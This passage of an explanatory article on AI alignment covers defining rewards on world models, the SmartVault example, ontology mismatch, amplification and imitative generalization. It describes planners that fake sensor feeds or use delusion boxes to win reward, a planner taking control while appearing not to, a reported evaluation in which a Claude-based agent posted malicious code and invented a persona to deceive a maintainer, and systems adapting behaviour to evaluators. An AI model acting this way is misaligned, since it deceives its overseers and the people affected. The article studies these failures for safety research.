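# World models that predict competitively and are understandable enough to define rewards on

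## What is the requirement, and why define rewards inside a world model?

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next, given the past and a choice of actions. A planning system uses a world model roughly as a chess program uses the rules of chess. The system tries many sequences of actions inside the model, scores the predicted futures with a rule called the reward function, and carries out the sequence with the best score. This is called planning by search. A strong search will find whatever the reward function scores highly, including futures that the people who wrote the function never thought of.

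A reward function can depend on observations and on latent variables. Observations are what sensors or users report, such as a camera frame, a temperature reading or a customer's rating. A latent variable is a quantity inside the model that represents something not directly observed, such as whether a certain object is in a certain room. The predictor is the trained system that contains the world model and outputs predicted observations, and today it is usually a large neural network. People can look at a predicted camera frame and decide whether they like it, but they cannot do that with the unlabelled numbers inside the network, so it is easier to define the reward on observations.

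Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the method of training language models on human ratings, argued in 2018 that this easy course fails once the planner is good enough. The alternative is to reward what the model implies is happening in the world. For that, the model has to be competitive, meaning that it predicts about as well as the best opaque model trained with similar data and computation. It also has to be understandable enough that people, with whatever help they have, can define a correct reward on its contents. Getting both properties from one model is difficult, though each is easy to get alone. A table of average rainfall by month is understandable, and a huge network trained on decades of satellite images may be competitive.

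### The 2018 benchmark and its repair

Christiano stated the requirement in March 2018 as part of a plan for fixing a hypothetical system, which he meant as a benchmark. He thought that somebody might well build such a system, that it would probably be unsafe, and that any safer design would have to match it. The system trains three components in parallel.

The first is a generative model, which serves as the predictor. It is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts a sequence one item at a time. Training maximises $\sum_t \log P(o_t \mid o_{<t}, a_{\le t})$, the log probability the model gives to the observations that actually occurred, where $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. Christiano remarked that this is a poor way to train such a model, but the argument doesn't depend on the training method.

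The second component is the reward function. People look at sequences of actions, along with the observations that the generative model predicts would result, and score each sequence. A network is then trained to predict the scores by supervised learning. People are mostly shown sequences that the system currently rates as promising, so they spend their effort on the ones the search is likely to pursue.

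The third is a pair of networks, a policy that proposes the next action and a value function that estimates how much reward will follow. They improve the same way as those in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible action sequences, samples their consequences from the generative model and scores them with the reward function. The policy then learns to predict the best action the search found, and the value function learns to predict the search's estimate of future reward. Better networks let the next search look further ahead with the same computation, and the cycle repeats.

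Christiano thought a system like this could plausibly outcompete humans decisively if its networks were very powerful. He saw two classes of problem in it. The first is that many different policy and value networks would score well in training, and some of them would encode goals that diverge from the intended ones as soon as circumstances change. The second is that the objective itself is wrong, even if training goes perfectly, because it rewards sequences of actions and observations that look good to people.

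Christiano considered two kinds of future that the human scorers might try to reward, and judged both unworkable. They could favour futures in which people stay in control. But observations show at best that people appear to be in control and feel that they are, and a planner can keep up that appearance while taking control itself. Or the scorers could favour futures that are good in themselves, but then they would have to evaluate the whole world, far into the future, using only the limited information from the sensors.

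Christiano proposed a separate fix for each of the two problems. He wanted reliability techniques to eliminate the bad behaviour that stray goals produce, though he had no settled definition of "bad" (resistance to human correction was his leading candidate). For the wrong objective, he turned to amplification, which answers a hard question by splitting it into many small steps, each of which a person could do or check. Amplification would supply a world model that meets two requirements. It must make competitive predictions, and people must understand it well enough to define a reward function on it. All of this must come without significant overhead, which is the factor of extra computation that an understandable model needs to match an opaque one. He claimed only that the research had a chance of succeeding.

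### Why rewarding observations fails

The standard illustration is the SmartVault from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), an imagined building full of sensors and actuators meant to protect a diamond. Nobody can operate the actuators by hand, so an AI does. Its predictor takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show. People judge the predicted footage, a network learns to predict their judgments, and a search picks the actions whose footage people should judge best. Apart from the policy and value networks, this setup is the same as the 2018 benchmark.

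Many of the candidate sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One may replace the diamond with a fake or put a false picture in front of the camera. The predicted footage would still show a diamond on its pedestal, so the judge would approve.

We can illustrate the choice with invented numbers. Plan A guards the diamond from a thief and succeeds with probability 0.9. It leaves the camera alone, so the camera shows the diamond exactly when the diamond is there. Plan B lets the thief take the diamond and fakes the camera feed, which works with probability 0.999. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the expected rewards are as follows.

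| Plan | Reward for "camera shows diamond" | Reward for "diamond in vault" |
|---|---|---|
| A: guard the diamond | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B: fake the feed | 0.999 | 0 |

A search that maximises the first column chooses B. A search that maximises the second chooses A. The predictor is the same in both cases and makes no error in either. In general, if $h$ is the history so far, $a$ a plan, $o$ the future observations and $z$ the latent variables, the two ways of scoring a plan are

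$$\text{score}_{\text{obs}}(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid h, a)\, R(o) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{score}_{\text{latent}}(a) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, a)\, R(z).$$

The first sum goes wrong whenever some way of faking the observations is more reliable than the best way of earning them honestly. This is uncommon with weak planners, which is why rewards on observations have worked well enough in games and factories. Christiano expects it to become common because what reaches a sensor is much less constrained than what the world is like. Guarding a diamond requires defeating every thief who comes, whereas faking the video feed requires controlling only one stream of pixels. A more accurate predictor doesn't help, because it assigns a higher probability to a working fake succeeding.

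The second sum requires the model to contain the relevant fact. Christiano and colleagues argue that it will, because a predictor that correctly forecasts the footage through complicated tampering, including what the camera shows after the tampering ends, must somehow represent the tampering. This argument rests on intuition, and it is strongest for predictors that are accurate about such cases. If it holds, the model already contains the missing information, and the problem is how to access it. Their approach is to train a reporter, a component that answers questions from the predictor's internal state. The 2018 plan was to learn the model in an accessible form from the start.

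### Would more sensors or more careful judges do?

If many cameras guarded the diamond, some of them watching the others, a thief or an AI would have to fool them all. Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are worth having but don't rely on them, partly because the defence may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and partly because a world in which people keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system is unstable.

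Suppose, using the numbers above, that the fake has to fool each of $n$ cameras separately, with probability 0.999 each time, while the honest plan still satisfies all of them with probability 0.9. The fake then works with probability $0.999^n$, which falls below 0.9 once there are 106 cameras, so adding sensors does help. But if a better search finds a trick that works with probability 0.9999 per camera, the owner needs 1,054 cameras before the honest plan is again more likely to succeed. Both figures assume that the fake's failures on different cameras are independent. If all the feeds pass through one recorder, a plan that corrupts the recorder can fake every feed at once, and its probability of success goes back to 0.999 however many cameras there are.

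Careful judges have a different problem, because the search favors the fakes they miss. If fakes were drawn at random, a judge who caught only one in ten would lower plan B's expected reward to about 0.899, slightly below plan A's. But if a thousand fakes are available and the judge would catch 990 of them, the search ends up among the other ten because those score well. The judge's average catch rate is therefore a poor guide to whether they would catch the most convincing fake the search can reach, which is what matters. A network trained to imitate the judge has the same problem, and it may make additional errors on footage unlike anything it saw in training.

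The judge is also part of the world that the plans act on. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports an example from Christiano's Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. During an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a software project and created a false persona to persuade the human maintainer that the request was reasonable. Christiano also said in the lectures that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Neither case involves a search over an explicit world model, so they don't test the SmartVault argument directly, but they are evidence against assuming that a system can't influence the person who approves the outcome.

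Better judging is still useful. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks that fixing faulty rewards and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control. Another option is to refuse to build planners that choose incomprehensible plans based on their predicted consequences. But Christiano and colleagues fear that such planners will be very effective, which would give somebody strong reasons to build one anyway.

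### An earlier proposal: utility on a learned model

The idea of moving the reward inside the model is older than the benchmark. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposed it as an answer to the delusion box, a problem Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had posed. The box is a function $d: O \to O$ applied to the environment's output. An agent chooses $d$ as part of its action, and from then on it observes the result of $d$ instead of the real output.

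Ring and Orseau argued that an agent will use the box if its reward is one of its observations. Suppose the box yields a reward of 1 at every step and honest effort yields $r < 1$ on average, and let $p$ be the agent's probability that the box exists. Using the box is worth at least $p$, while leaving it alone is worth at most $rp + (1-p)$. Using the box is therefore better whenever $p > 1/(2-r)$, which is about 0.91 for $r = 0.9$. The agent can bring $p$ as close to 1 as it likes by exploring its surroundings.

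Hibbard started from introspection. With the family dogs out of sight, Hibbard was still confident that they were in the kitchen and reasonably happy, and cared about the dogs themselves and not about any sight or sound of them. To give an artificial agent the same arrangement, Hibbard computed utility (the paper's term for what the reward function assigns) in two steps. The agent first infers a model $q$ of its environment from its history $h$, choosing the program that maximises $P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$, where the prior $\rho(q) = 2^{-|q|}$ favours short programs. It then scores the history by the internal states $z$ of that model:

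$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z).$$

This is the latent score from the SmartVault example in slightly different notation.

Hibbard saw that the designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned anything, so they cannot refer to a variable in a model that doesn't exist yet. They can instead write a specification, for example that the utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy, and an algorithm must later match "John Smith" and "healthy" to structures in the learned model. Designers who know nothing about the environment cannot write such a specification, but Hibbard thought they would usually know enough about the physical world.

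The environment in the paper's first example has three on-off variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. At each step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, $v$ takes the previous value of $r$, and $s$ becomes the exclusive-or of the previous $r$ and $v$, flipped with probability 0.01. The agent observes $s$ and $v$ but not $r$. Its utility is 1 when its action variable equals "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise. The agent also has a delusion box, a switch that lets it overwrite both observations.

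Hibbard proves that an agent that has learned the right model leaves the switch alone. If $p$ is now its probability that $r$ is on, the most reward it can expect from a guess is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. It therefore gains by being certain about $r$, which requires accurate readings of the other two variables. Every step it spends in the box adds a one percent chance of a flip that it would miss. False observations, which were a source of reward for Ring and Orseau's agents, therefore reduce the reward this agent can expect.

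Hibbard gives examples rather than a theorem about a broad class of agents, and notes that the incentive to keep observing vanishes if the environment is deterministic and the agent has already learned it. The larger gap is in matching the specification to variables in the model. With only three variables, one of them unobserved, there is little room for a mismatch, yet Hibbard grants that the specification may fit no variable or several. For richer models, the paper assumes that suitable matching algorithms exist. Finding one for a network with billions of parameters is most of the difficulty, and it corresponds to the "understandable" half of Christiano's requirement.

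Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a counterexample showing that defining utility on the state of the world, rather than on raw observations, is not enough to remove the incentive to tamper. If the state includes the agent's own tampering, and the utility function returns the reward signal the agent receives in that state, then utility is highest exactly where tampering has fixed the signal at 1. A utility function that depends only on the rest of the state, excluding the tampering, appears to avoid this problem. In SmartVault terms, "the diamond is in the vault" and "the camera's picture contains a diamond" can both be variables inside the model. Because they nearly always agree under ordinary conditions, whoever defines the reward has to be able to tell which variable is which.

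The question is still open at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal overview from June 2026, lists "something to align to" among the ingredients ARC still needs, meaning a well-defined function that scores how good a model's outputs or states of the world are. It treats the difference between making the world good and making the user think so as a real technical problem, and its author considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

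### Why the model must also be competitive

Christiano's ideal is a safe AI as efficient and capable as the best system anyone could build by any means, so a crude model with a few dozen labelled variables won't do, even if it is easy to understand. In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, he points out that it is easy to avoid building an unsafe AI, since one can always build a spreadsheet instead, and that the only question is how much one has to give up. Ideally, the safe system would need no extra engineering for each domain and not much more data or computation, and its designers would not have to avoid particular techniques.

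The essay also gives a more exact test. The additional resources needed for alignment should grow sublinearly, so that the fraction going to alignment research and run-time overhead shrinks towards zero as systems become more powerful. Suppose an opaque model uses $C$ units of computation and an understandable one that predicts equally well uses $C + 10\sqrt{C}$. At $C = 100$ the understandable model needs twice as much computation, but the extra computation falls to 10 percent at $C = 10{,}000$ and 1 percent at a million, so the model passes. It would fail if it always needed twice as much, however good it was otherwise. Christiano and colleagues use a simpler standard for the SmartVault, which is that a solution may use only slightly more computation than it takes to train the unaligned benchmark.

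The requirement is this strict mainly because people will skip safety measures that put them at a disadvantage. If reliable control means a weaker product, the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe, and more cautious developers must take similar risks or fall behind. Regulation could stop this within a country, though with difficulty. Stopping it between countries is harder, because a state that holds back its own industry may lose ground to one that doesn't. In his 2026 interview with Patel, Christiano described a further pressure. If a developer builds a very powerful system and then delays its use for safety reasons, the system may leak or be stolen in the meantime.

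Requiring competitiveness also helps researchers judge their methods honestly. Christiano finds it easy to tell whether a method is plausibly competitive, but very hard to tell how far an uncompetitive method will fall short. Researchers who allow "some" loss of performance can therefore talk themselves into accepting a method that loses far too much.

This part of the case depends more on politics than on machine learning, and one can reject it. Christiano accepts that reliable alignment will involve some overhead, and that more overhead makes the coordination problem harder but not hopeless. The strict test is the right one if governments can't hold every serious developer to the same rules. If they could, a world model with twice the overhead, or even ten times, might be fine to use.

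Predictive accuracy would matter even without rivals. Hibbard's later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that errors in an agent's model of its environment cause errors in any utility function that rests on the model. A learned model is always an approximation, because the agent has seen a limited history and has limited computation. Suppose a crude model of the SmartVault does not represent one way to swap the diamond. Even if people understand every variable in the model, and "diamond in vault" means what they intend, the model will still assign that variable a high probability after the swap, and the search will receive the reward.

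## How understandable does the model have to be?

People can understand a world model to very different degrees, and each degree supports a different reward. The most demanding is following every step of the model's computation. People might instead know what each variable stands for but not how the model computes its value. Or they might see nothing inside the model and still get a true answer to any plain question, such as whether the diamond is on its pedestal. The least demanding is being able to read only the few variables that the reward uses.

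| What people understand | Reward they can define | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every step of the computation | Any function of the model's contents, after checking how each variable behaves in new situations | The steps may be clear and never mention anything people care about |
| A correct name for every variable | Any function of the named variables | A name that fits ordinary cases may fail in strange ones |
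| True answers to plain questions | A score that people give a plan after asking about it | People may not ask the question that matters |
| The few variables the reward uses | A fixed task, such as "the diamond is in the vault" | The reward ignores side effects |

Nobody can follow every step of today's large networks. In late 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that nobody really knows how large language models work internally. Neel Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, describes in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* how his team shifted to testing its methods on measurable tasks with current models.

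Even legible steps would not make a model understandable enough to define rewards on. Christiano and colleagues imagine that the aliens who simulate our universe give us the code and a renderer that turns the simulation into video. People could read every rule, but they would still have to find out which parts of the simulation correspond to everyday things. Finding the right correspondence might take a few years, whereas working out the rules by ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands, and the correspondence might be obvious once found. But Christiano and colleagues want a general account of how people would recognise the right correspondence for any model they might receive, and they don't have one.

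For a narrow task, reading only the variables that the reward uses may take much less work than understanding the whole model. But people still have to choose the right variable, and "the diamond is in the vault" is easy to confuse with variables that nearly always agree with it. To tell them apart, people have to see how each one relates to other variables, such as those for the camera, so they need to understand some of those too. This reward also ignores side effects, so it doesn't penalize a planner for sealing the vault with a guard inside.

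### Finding the diamond

Christiano and colleagues give a simple example of how a human concept might relate to a model's variables. A person has a variable for the diamond's location, with possible values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a variable $c_{xyz}$ for every position $(x,y,z)$, which records what is there. To translate, we go through the positions until we find the diamond, then set the person's variable to the value that includes those coordinates.

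If the model is uncertain, the reward is a probability. The diamond can be in only one place, so

$$P(\text{diamond in vault}) = \sum_{(x,y,z)\,\in\,\text{vault}} P(c_{xyz} = \text{diamond}).$$

Suppose the model puts probability 0.6 on the pedestal, 0.3 on a spot on the floor and 0.1 on a van outside. The reward is then 0.9. For a vault five metres on each side and a one-centimetre grid, the sum has 125 million terms, but a programmer could write it in a few lines of code. The programmer needs to know what the coordinates and entries mean, but not how the model predicts them.

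Other options are harder. A robber's pack moves, unlike the vault, so that option needs further functions to locate the robber and the pack. If the entries record only materials, a thief could swap in another real diamond without changing the sum, so the owner would have to define the reward on the object's history. Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say precisely what such functions should compute in general, or even why we should expect them to exist. Their intuition is that the predictor and the person's model both predict well because both correspond to reality, so a translation should go from the predictor's variables to reality and then to the person's concepts.

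### When the variables do not line up

An ontology is the set of things and properties that a person or a model uses to describe the world. The coordinate model's ontology differs from its owner's, but a short function connects the two. An ontology mismatch is serious when the connection is long, obscure or missing.

The standard example of a mismatch between a person's concepts and a model's is lower-level physics. People think about solid objects, while the model represents only atoms, or fields that change constantly. If a person asks whether this is the chair somebody sat on a minute ago, the answer drawn from the model should be "yes", even though nothing in the model's ontology persists from one minute to the next. This is because "it's the same chair" is the person's explanation of why it looks the same, and that explanation would be false if somebody had secretly replaced the chair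 with a lookalike. Christiano and colleagues think this kind of mismatch is useful for examples but not very likely in practice. They also think it might be relatively easy to handle, since scientists could track how the new structures make up the old ones.

A model may also use higher-level concepts that people lack. It might predict how a society will change using principles about how ideas spread, without referring to what any individual wants or believes. Its forecasts could still imply a great deal about individuals, but it would have no variable for individual wellbeing that people could use to define a reward.

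Christiano and colleagues worry most about a "messy" mismatch, which fits neither description. The model might mix rules for how to think with beliefs about particular things, or reason from a tangle of correlations with no hierarchy. They cite language models, in which researchers recognise some structures but fail to recognise many others. They acknowledge that this is an argument from ignorance, and they also find it plausible that such models use mostly human concepts. Whether the models do is partly an empirical question, and a later section covers the evidence.

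Labeling the variables doesn't remove the danger, because training could keep a variable called "diamond" while changing what it stands for. Christiano and colleagues note that this may be worse than losing the variable, because people might not notice the change.

### Values that refer to a person's own model

The human concept may itself be faulty, whereas so far the difficulty has been finding a sound concept in the model. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) treats a person as an ideal reasoner who picks the action $a$ that maximises $E[u(X) \mid a]$, where $X$ stands for the variables in the person's own model of the world. Most of these variables are latent. Like Hibbard with the dogs, people care about the things themselves, including things they will never find out about. Yet the variables are defined only inside the person's model. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants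 ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what would count as giving this person what they want.

An AI that plans with the person's model inherits that model's mistakes and predicts badly, but a better model may not contain the inputs of $u$. Christiano's two requirements conflict in the same way.

Asking people to rank outcomes may not avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures from possible worlds. They rate worlds lower when they see mass graves, mostly in pictures of news reports, but miss killings that the pictures don't show. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news. Ranking actions instead requires people to predict the consequences with their own models, and a premodern thinker's model would have had no variables for genetic engineering.

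Ghosts are an extreme case. Wentworth thinks that at least some latent variables correspond to something in the world. "Tree" refers to a pattern that occurs in many places, and examining one tree tells you about others, so even an alien with a very different model could discover the pattern. Most of the things we would have to refer to when defining a reward for keeping people safe seem more like trees than ghosts.

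Some cases fall in between. Christiano and colleagues consider people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes the flu, and an AI whose model contains viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, and people can explain such a cluster only by miasma, the AI should answer that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern they attribute to it. If a terrorist poisoned everyone on the guest list, the AI should answer that there was no miasma. This rule interprets a mistaken concept as referring to whatever plays its role. Christiano and colleagues leave the exact boundary to philosophy and wouldn't fault a method for getting it wrong.

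### Goals that outlive their ontology

A mismatch can also appear after people have defined the reward, when the agent learns a better model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. For example, designers might ask an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the motion of atoms. If the agent then replaces classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, its goal no longer refers to anything in its model.

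De Blanc's remedy is to translate the goal automatically. Let $U$ be the utility function on the states of the old model, and let $\phi$ turn each state of the new model into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average of $U$ over that distribution. To choose $\phi$, de Blanc adds a second map $\psi$ in the other direction and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. Starting from a new state, one should be able to translate it into the old model, predict the result of an action there, translate back, and get roughly what the new model predicts. The two models should also agree about what the sensors will show. Formally, the maps minimise

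$$\sum_x \left[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) \right] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi),$$

where $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ are the old and new models' transition probabilities under action $x$, $A_0$ and $A_1$ are their sensor probabilities, and $D$ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence, summed over starting states) measures how badly the second set of probabilities approximates the first.

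De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent first believes the corridor has four cells, then learns it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best of ten runs of a simple search matched the new ends with the old ones and split the middle cell almost evenly between the two old interior cells (weights 0.503 and 0.496). The translated goal gives utility 1 to the right end and 0 to every other cell, as common sense suggests. The same map would work less well for a goal defined on an interior cell. If the agent had wanted the second cell from the left, the middle cell would also get a utility of about a half, though the original goal doesn't determine whether that cell should count.

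De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. Christiano and colleagues point out a worse flaw: it rewards tampering. Suppose the new model of the corridor includes states in which the agent sits still wearing a headset that imitates the corridor perfectly. The old model has no headsets, so the best match for the imitation right end is the real right end, and the agent gets full utility for sitting still in the headset. The translation preserves everything the old model predicted about the sensors, and a good fake satisfies all of those predictions.

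Another approach is to translate no concepts at all. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal, would locate one chosen person inside the AI's world model and infer what that person wants from the model's predictions of what they would do. The inferred utility function $U$ is defined directly on the model's own latent states. Its weight is proportional to

$$\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{P(\text{a random policy does better than the person, as judged by } U)},$$

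where $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $U$. A candidate therefore scores well if it is simple and the person is unusually good at achieving it. A 40-bit candidate on which only one random policy in $2^{60}$ beats the person gets a weight of $2^{20}$, while a 30-bit candidate on which one in $2^{35}$ does gets only $2^{5}$.

People would then have to identify only one thing in the model, a whole person. But according to the proposal itself, it is unclear, even in principle, how to identify all the computations that a neural network represents. Ontology mismatch also remains a problem, because what is simple to state in the model's terms may be strange in ours. The preference for short programs could therefore select a goal that the person would reject.

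### Could plain questions be enough?

Christiano and colleagues want true answers to plain questions, and they argue that even a narrow version of this may be enough. Narrow elicitation covers only questions that people already understand and whose answers would be unambiguous to someone who knew what was happening. It excludes borderline cases, unfamiliar concepts, and the question "How good are the consequences of this plan?"

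The questions that matter most are about why things look normal. A camera that shows healthy people may be pointed at healthy people, or at a video, robots, frightened actors, or the original people with machines controlling some of their neurons. Each alternative looks normal only because somebody deliberately made it look that way. People need to know that the ordinary explanation is false, but they don't need the details. Suppose a tiny machine has replaced the relevant part of Bob's brain and makes him say that the capital of France is Paris. It is plainly wrong to say that Bob answered from memory. But if the machine only nudges Bob to say "7" when somebody asks for a random number, "chance" is an acceptable explanation, because nobody had a better one in mind.

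Turning such answers into a utility function takes several steps. A person looks at the versions of themselves that might exist in 24 hours under different plans. They ask whether each version has eaten, is unhurt and really is as it appears, then choose the one they would most trust with further decisions. The AI then predicts whom that version would choose, and so on through a long chain of delegates. The last delegate judges the original plans. People who have had time to learn and reflect will evaluate the distant future, so nobody has to do it today. The AI has to keep people safe, gain resources and influence for them, and let them decide later how to use these, but it doesn't have to predict their conclusions in detail.

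This removes one worry, since the model need not contain a variable for "good". But the argument relies on two strong assumptions. Keeping people safe and fairly happy has to be easy even while the AI competes for influence, and people have to accept that AI will mostly do the basics until they decide what they want. Errors can also enter the chain. If each daily step had one chance in ten thousand of going wrong, the chance of at least one error in ten years would be about 31 percent. Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life carries the same risk, because everybody leaves their affairs to tomorrow's self. That is a fair reply for random errors, but it is less reassuring when a powerful search chooses among possible tomorrows, because the search may favour errors that make its plans look good. To limit this, they would have people outside a possible future judge it, so that the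 AI gains nothing by making the people inside it easy to please.

The largest gap in narrow elicitation is manipulation that nobody can recognise. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer whose ten-second advert leads a viewer, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. The true answers to narrow questions are all reassuring, because the viewer is alive, well fed and thinking for themselves. Narrow elicitation cannot show whether the outcome came about by chance or through a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand.

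The suggested defence is to average over the conclusions people would reach after different influences that look equally harmless beforehand. If only one of a thousand such adverts produces a paperclip enthusiast, that conclusion gets a weight of one in a thousand. But averaging can also give the wrong result. If people stay sane in the long run with only one of a thousand possible mixtures of air, the familiar one, then the average would mostly reflect the views of people who had gone insane. Christiano and colleagues would make an exception for whatever is closest to the conditions people are adapted to, and they say the whole idea needs much more work. Averaging also requires the AI to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, including what adversaries might have done, and true answers about one predicted future don't include that. So plain questions may be enough to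 specify what we want, but the people asking them need some other protection.

### Learning from people who misunderstand

People will often be mistaken about what they are judging. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) works out what a system can still learn from their ratings. It assumes that a person values an outcome by adding up what its features are worth to them. The function $\lambda(\xi)$ lists how strongly each feature is present in a course of events $\xi$, and $R$ lists what each feature is worth to the person. The true value is then $G(\xi) = \langle \lambda(\xi), R\rangle$, the sum of each feature's strength times its worth. But the person sees only an observation $o$ and forms a belief $\epsilon(o)$ about the features, so their rating is $\langle \epsilon(o), R\rangle$. Lang and Forré call $\lambda$ the person's ontology, and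 together with $\epsilon$ it makes up most of what they call a human belief model.

One of the paper's examples is an evaluator of computer code who cares about four features. The beliefs below come from the paper, but the ratings are invented and assume that security vulnerabilities are worth −5, syntax errors −2, simplicity 1 and validity 3.

| Sample | Believed features (vulnerability, syntax error, simplicity, validity) | Rating |
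|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 4 |
| C | (0, 3, 0, 2) | 0 |
| D | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 3 |

Sample D has the features (1, 0, 0, 1), but the evaluator misses the vulnerability. A system that attributes the rating to what the sample actually contains will infer that vulnerabilities are worth 0. A system that knows the evaluator's beliefs correctly infers the other three values but cannot determine the value of a vulnerability, since even +100 would fit the ratings. If the evaluator then spots the vulnerability in a fifth sample with the same features and gives that sample a rating of −2, the only value that fits is −5, even though the evaluator still misreads sample D.

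In general, $E$ turns feature values into ratings, $\Lambda$ turns them into the true values of outcomes, and $V$ is the set of feature values that prior knowledge allows. The remaining ambiguity is the set $\Lambda(\ker E \cap V)$, where $\ker E$ contains the changes to feature values that leave every rating the same. The ambiguity disappears exactly when every allowed change that preserves the ratings also preserves the value of every possible outcome. This is guaranteed if each outcome's true features are a weighted sum of features that people believed they saw in some observation. Prior knowledge helps by shrinking $V$. In another of the paper's examples, a system needs four rated stories to learn a child's tastes, but only three if it already knows that such children like scary stories exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons.

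Nobody has a list of a real person's features and beliefs, so Lang and Forré also prove a result that doesn't require one. A substitute belief model is enough if it can reproduce every combination of ratings and true values that the real one can, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. One sufficient condition is that some linear map, which nobody has to find, turns the substitute's features into the person's, both for what is there and for what the person believes is there. So in principle, people could define a correct reward on variables they cannot name.

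Lang and Forré suggest using a large neural network's internal variables as the substitute features. A second version of the network would imitate the evaluator's limited understanding, for example by being prompted to think like a typical evaluator. The system would learn the reward from the imitation's variables and then apply it to the original network's variables. They haven't tested this, and they regard the imitation as the most speculative part. The result also assumes that values are linear in the features and that people recognise each kind of harm that can occur at least some of the time. If nobody ever believes that a certain harm is present, the ratings contain no information about it, and the system must rely on prior knowledge to treat it as bad.

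## Can the model be learned in a form people understand from the start?

If people define a reward on an opaque network's own variables, as Lang and Forré suggest, they must either trust variables they don't understand or work out afterwards what those variables mean. Training could instead produce a model that people can read from the start, and Christiano has proposed two ways to do this. Amplification, from his 2018 plan, builds the model out of reasoning steps that a person could check. Imitative generalization, from 2020, searches for a human-readable guide to the world that lets people predict the data as well as possible.

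### Building the model out of small steps

An amplified world model starts from the same data an opaque predictor would train on. People, or networks that imitate them, reason about the data in small steps. In the SmartVault, one step might be to watch ten seconds of footage and note that a door opened after a certain motor ran. Another might combine twenty such notes into a rule about the motor, and a later step might apply the rule to a new plan. A prediction then rests on a tree of steps, and a person could check any one of them.

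If every question in a tree splits into ten smaller ones and the splitting goes six levels deep, a single prediction needs a million answers at the bottom. Distillation reduces this work by training a network to give the tree's final answer directly. The network first learns to imitate single steps. A person then answers a harder question with the help of ten of the network's answers, and the network learns to produce the person's answer without the intermediate work. Each round adds a level, so after six rounds one run of the network replaces the million answers, provided that its copying errors don't accumulate.

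But the finished network stores its conclusions as unlabelled numbers, just as an opaque predictor does, so the plan needs decoders to turn those numbers into something people can read. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes Christiano's later description of a suitable representation, in which a complex object relates to slightly simpler objects, and these to simpler ones still, until a person can read the result. The numbers for "the vault at noon" might decode into a short description that mentions the door, the guard and the pedestal, each with its own numbers to decode further. A person decodes only the parts that bear on the question.

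The reward uses the same representation. To score a plan, people ask whether the diamond is still in the vault, and the reasoning steps they use to answer this unpack the same numbers the network uses to predict the footage. People don't have to match their concepts to an unfamiliar model afterwards, because human reasoning steps produced the model's concepts.

It is less clear why such a model would predict competitively. Training an opaque network adjusts billions of numbers at once to fit the data, and explicit reasoning may not fit the data as well. Amplification also gives people a way to check a proposed rule about the motor, but not an efficient way to find the rule. That search is central to imitative generalization.

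### Searching for a guide to the data

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version of the scheme, which Christiano had called "learning the prior". Someone has a dataset $D$ of examples $x$ with known labels $y$, and wants labels for other examples, $D'$, which may differ from those in $D$. The usual method fits a network to $D$ and runs it on $D'$. The network's labels for unfamiliar examples then depend on the patterns its architecture and training favour, including patterns that any person would dismiss.

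Imitative generalization looks instead for a guide $z$, which could be a long text about how the world works. The best guide is the one that people find plausible and that also helps them predict the known labels:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[\log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P_H(y \mid x, z)\Big].$$

$P_H(z)$ is the prior, the probability people would give the guide before seeing any data. $P_H(y \mid x, z)$ is the likelihood, the probability a person would give to label $y$ for example $x$ if everything in the guide were true. Nobody has to think about more than one example at a time, so the dataset can be far too large for a person to read. People still can't make millions of these judgments, so networks imitate them. Training goes as follows:

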